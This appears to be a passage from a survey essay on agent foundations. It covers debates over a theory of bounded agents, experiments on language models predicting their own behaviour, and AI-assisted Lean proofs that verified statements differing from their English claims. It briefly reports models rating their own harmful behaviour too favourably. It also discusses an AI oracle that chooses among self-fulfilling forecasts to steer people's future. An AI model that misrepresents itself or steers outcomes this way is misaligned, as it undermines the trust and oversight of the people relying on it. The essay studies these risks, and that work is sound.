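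Wyeth compares agency to life. All organisms evolved, and most share features such as DNA, but they work by many different mechanisms. Similarly, some principles may apply to all agents while the details vary. Wyeth considers expected utility maximisation quite satisfactory as a theory of ideal agents, but there may be no single elegant theory of agents with limited time and memory, only different models for different aspects of what they do.

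Some of the results so far fit this expectation. The formula for AIXI takes one line, but whether PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself when both have limited proof searches depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. Unlike the original theorem, the bounded version of Löb's theorem needs conditions on how the proof system writes numbers. Logical induction is a partial exception because one simple condition implies many properties of a limited reasoner, though only in the long run.

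Wyeth's post drew several objections. One respondent argued that "we are confused" means that the standard theory has anomalies, which are clues to a better one. The respondent added that physicists before Einstein also had many accurate equations involving space and time. Wyeth answered that Einstein had started from a specific problem, the constant speed of light, and that most progress outside physics doesn't consist of replacing one elegant theory with another.

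A second respondent pointed out that a theory of limited agents should approach the theory of unlimited agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory would have to do this, but the requirement doesn't show that a clean theory exists.

A third respondent used the comparison with life to argue against Wyeth. Biologists in 1900 knew about evolution but not about the networks through which genes regulate one another. They lacked a fundamental concept and could not have said which one. The respondent also doubted that researchers can study only the parts of an agent that matter for safety. An agent that rewrites itself may discard those parts, so researchers first need to understand which parts will last.

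Wyeth still thinks it is a mistake to study minds in general when the goal is to understand something narrower, such as trust. A designer doesn't have to understand every possible agent, because building one thing that works predictably is often easier than checking whether an arbitrary thing works. The theorem about gates is compatible with this approach, because a designer can restrict the proposed updates to ones that a program can check.

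### A theory that nobody has tested

In a long comment on Altair's post, a critic makes a different objection. Researchers can't experiment on superintelligent machines, but they can study people and run cheap experiments on AI models that already act somewhat like agents. If a theory of agency applies to neither people nor these models, the critic sees no reason to expect that it will apply to the first very powerful AI systems.

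The critic also thinks the famous successes of pure mathematics are misleading, because people remember the few abstract ideas that turned out to describe the world and forget the many that didn't. Computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, so assuming that agency will have one too is risky. Even a correct theorem may omit what its users need to know. For example, a proof that an algorithm's running time grows slowly is of little use if the algorithm takes too long on every input anyone cares about. The result that two DupocBots cooperate has this weakness, because nobody knows how large their search limit has to be.

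Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes matter at scales that physicists can't observe. Altair replied that this was a misconception. He is trying to understand agency in general and wants a theory that makes testable predictions about present and near-future systems. He added that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took several more years.

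That reply answers the charge of indifference to evidence, but it is also an admission that there is nothing yet to test. Another defender of the field pointed to the thought experiments of Galileo and Einstein, and added that most experiments lead nowhere too, so a high failure rate isn't a particular objection to theory. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists later tested and corrected them, and discarded some of them.

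Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction led one researcher to expect that language models would approximate the ideal predictor reasonably well using only the examples in their prompts, with no extra training. He reported that they apparently do, but called the connection very loose.

Some results need testing more than others. No experiment could refute Löb's theorem or the diagonal argument, but experiments can show whether a particular agent meets the conditions, for example whether it sees a forecast of its own action before it acts. The guarantees for ideal agents need more support, because a proof that reflective AIXI learns to predict other agents doesn't show that an agent without an oracle will do so even approximately.

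### Whether a rough self-model is enough

Another sceptical argument is that real agents don't need an exact self-model. Someone imagining how a conversation will go pictures what a reasonable person would say, and is often close enough without simulating her own brain. An artificial agent could likewise keep a small, approximate model of its own behaviour, which would fit in its memory and run without starting an endless chain of simulations.

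One objection to rough self-models is that the agent would be estimating the result of a computation it hasn't finished, so it would need a way to handle logical uncertainty. That is a reason to want a theory of rough self-models, but it doesn't show that they fail in practice.

Some of the earlier problems also arise for rough self-models. An agent that acts against its forecast will falsify a rough forecast as easily as an exact one. The agent that went left because only a cosmic ray could send it right had an accurate self-model and still made its mistake, so a less precise model would not have helped.

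But an agent might rarely face such cases. We need experiments to learn how well a rough self-model works the rest of the time. Language models are convenient subjects because a researcher can ask a model what it would do, then run it many times and compare its answer with its behavior.

### Predicting the next answer

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 796 problems of four kinds. In one kind, a model had to say what a given word, from the first to the tenth, would be in its answer to a prompt. The researchers didn't let it write anything first, because it could then have written out the answer and counted the words. The best model was right 60 per cent of the time and the worst 38 per cent.

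In another kind of test, the model read an ethical dilemma and predicted which of two actions it would choose after reasoning at length. The researchers compared the prediction with the choices it made in ten such runs. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to those choices than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas. This is a practical case of logical uncertainty, since the model estimated the result of reasoning it had not carried out.

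Naphade and colleagues also had the models predict one another. On average, a model predicted itself better than the others predicted it. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 per cent of the time. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own behaviour.

Similarity might explain the gap instead. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models were better at predicting other models that resembled them. Every model resembles itself most, and the study found no further advantage for self-prediction. A model might therefore predict itself well just by answering the question as it normally would, without representing itself.

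### Predicting a tendency

When people say they know themselves, they usually mean more than that they can guess their next word. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether twelve versions of language models know their own tendencies, using nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set, they asked a model questions in many academic subjects and measured how often it gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The model also had to predict this rate for each subject.

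Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measurements, and 0 means that they are unrelated. They compared the models' predictions about themselves with several alternatives:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
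| The model, about itself, given its results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but the models did about equally well whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The models also described themselves too favourably. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, not a model of themselves.

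The result is limited because in some tests the models behaved so similarly that there was little distinctive to know about any one of them. On tests of ability, only about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, compared with about 97 per cent on some tests of following rules while carrying out a task. In the longer tasks, the models saw only the starting position, so their poor predictions there may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction, and not just a lack of self-knowledge.

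The studies by Naphade and colleagues and by Blandfort and Pawar are compatible, because predicting one answer is a different task from predicting a rate across many situations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained a Llama model to predict its own answers to single prompts, its accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but the correlation between its predicted and measured rates hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that this is because the computation that produces an answer contains information about it, but no single computation contains a general tendency. Emmy is in a similar position when she has her own code but hasn't worked out what it does.

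*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own decisions helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

### When self-knowledge changes the self

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about their own tendencies by training them on records of their behaviour. The models learned to predict themselves better in the areas covered by the training, but the training also changed their behaviour. Let $M_0$ be the original model, and let $G(M)$ be the model that results from training $M_0$ on a record of how $M$ behaves:

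$$G(M)=\text{finetune}\bigl(M_0,\ \text{behaviour}(M)\bigr).$$

One round of training produces $G(M_0)$, which has learned to describe $M_0$. That description also fits $G(M_0)$ only if the two models behave alike. The target is therefore a fixed point, a model $M$ that behaves the same way as $G(M)$, just as the target for the traffic office's forecast was a fixed point.

One round came closer to a fixed point for a Gemma model than for a Llama model. Training changed the Gemma model by about 0.05 on a measure of how readily a model agrees, and the Llama model by about 0.27. So the Gemma model's description of itself was nearly up to date, while the Llama model's partly described the model before training. Further rounds might make the description match the behaviour, or they might keep overshooting, as the traffic office's corrections would have done if the outcome had been $1-p$.

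### Different inputs and different outputs

A self-model might also tell an agent what it would have done in other circumstances. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given change to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one case, a Gemma model had to explain a short program containing the function call `randomNum(10, 2)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of possible results as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named `max` and `min`, which suggest a range. When the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

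Karvonen and colleagues turned many such cases into yes-or-no questions. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15. Models trained on these questions became substantially better at answering new ones, including questions about prompts from a different source. So training can improve a rough self-model, and the improvement can carry over to some new cases.

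A model doesn't strictly need a self-model to tell what it would have decided in other circumstances, because it could run a copy of itself in those circumstances. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly failed to estimate such decisions. The researchers then let the models send a different prompt to copies of themselves and read the answer. The simulations don't go on endlessly as long as the copy answers without calling another copy.

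But these questions are easier in principle than Emmy's question about the other button. They are about what the same program would do with a different input, which is a definite fact that anyone can find out by running it. Emmy has to suppose that her program gives a different output for the same input. A deterministic program never does that, so no run can show her what would follow, and success in these experiments doesn't help define what an untaken action would have led to.

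The experiments also leave out the situations that make self-prediction paradoxical. The researchers measured the models' behaviour separately from their predictions, so the models had no forecast to follow or contradict when they acted. The models also did not have to decide whether to trust a successor. Average scores would reveal little about a diagonal argument anyway, because it needs only one case where a forecaster fails.

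In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compare language models with a formal standard based on the recursion theorem. A program meets the standard if it can obtain an adequate description of itself, simulate its own operation and use the description to change itself. Zhang and colleagues find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, and no evidence that any meets the full standard. They acknowledge that this is a judgement about how the models are built and doesn't follow from the recursion theorem alone.

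The experiments on self-prediction could not settle that question, because a model might predict its answers well without a complete description of itself, and a program with its complete source code might predict itself badly. The experiments do support the sceptics' narrower point that a system can do useful work with a poor self-model. They don't show that a poor self-model would be enough for an agent that rewrites itself or deals with copies of itself.

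### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Formal theories can hide gaps, though the usual argument for them is that they expose gaps in verbal theories. In 2026 Abram Demski, who had worked on the tiling theorems, described two months of AI-assisted research with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors. They wanted to use logical induction to model both human intellectual progress and AI systems as they improve, and then ask when people would be justified in trusting an AI.

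Claude Opus 4.8 produced most of the mathematics, with occasional second opinions from GPT-5.5. Demski asked Claude to check everything in Lean, the language that Duclaux and colleagues used for their games between programs, but had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. Instead, Demski studied the arguments in ordinary mathematical prose and questioned the AI about whether the Lean versions matched the claims. Several times this exposed a large gap between the claims in English and what Lean had verified, and Demski expected that there were more such gaps.

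In these cases, Lean had correctly verified a statement that differed from the English claim. Demski notes that it is easy to fudge a result by adding assumptions, and that Lean can't distinguish a good model of the world from a bad one. An impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought carefully about the subject. That evidence is weaker now because an AI will produce such a model on request, so people still have to judge whether the model is any good.

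We can learn something about real agents from a theorem only if the proof establishes the formal statement, the English explanation matches that statement, the explanation captures the intuition behind it, and the intuition is true of the world. Lean checks only the first of these conditions. It does this better than most human readers, and the Lean work on program games uncovered a false claim about DIMCID in an earlier paper.

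The connection between a statement and its explanation can fail even in a very short theorem. Suppose the explanation is "an agent can trust a successor that acts only on proofs", and someone offers this as the formal version:

```
theorem trust (Action : Type) (does : Action → Prop)
    (Proves : Prop → Prop) (G : Prop)
    (rule : ∀ b, does b → Proves (does b → G))
    (sound : ∀ S, Proves S → S)
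    (b : Action) (h : does b) : G :=
  sound _ (rule b h) h
```

The `rule` assumption is that the successor takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves the goal `G`. The `sound` assumption is that everything the successor proves is true. The theorem's conclusion is that if the successor takes any action, `G` holds. The last line is the whole proof, and it is correct.

The proof requires the assumption called `sound`, which the Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from proving about a successor that uses the same theory. The theorem shows that the successor will succeed if its proofs are reliable. The explanation includes the stronger claim that the first agent has grounds to rely on them.

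The names in the code are misleading too. The theorem doesn't require `Proves` to have anything to do with proofs. It could stand for any property of statements. If it stood for truth, `sound` would mean only that true statements are true. Lean doesn't check whether names match what they stand for, so a reader who trusted them could easily miss this.

Assumptions can also contradict one another. Suppose someone added that every true statement has a proof, and that some statement $D$ is true exactly when it has no proof. Together with `sound`, these assumptions produce a contradiction, by the knower paradox. Lean would then accept a proof of any conclusion, although no agent could meet all the assumptions. One safeguard is to construct an example that meets all of a theorem's assumptions, which shows that they are consistent. But a consistent assumption can still supply most of the conclusion,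 as the coordination assumption does in the tiling proof for UDT 1.0.

An accurate explanation of a theorem may still miss the intuition that made people want the theorem. People who ask whether an agent can trust its later self are usually thinking of decisions the agent can't foresee. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 involves no such decisions, and checking its proof wouldn't reveal the omission.

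The intuition itself may not fit the world. The gaps Demski lists include the model's naive decision theory, which ignores updateless reasoning, and its failure to deal with self-fulfilling prophecies. An AI that picked among self-fulfilling forecasts, like the oracle in Heitzig's startup example, could be right every time while choosing which future people get. A theorem that treated accuracy as a sufficient reason for trust would justify trusting this AI, and neither checking the proof in Lean nor examining the AI's record of correct forecasts would reveal the problem.
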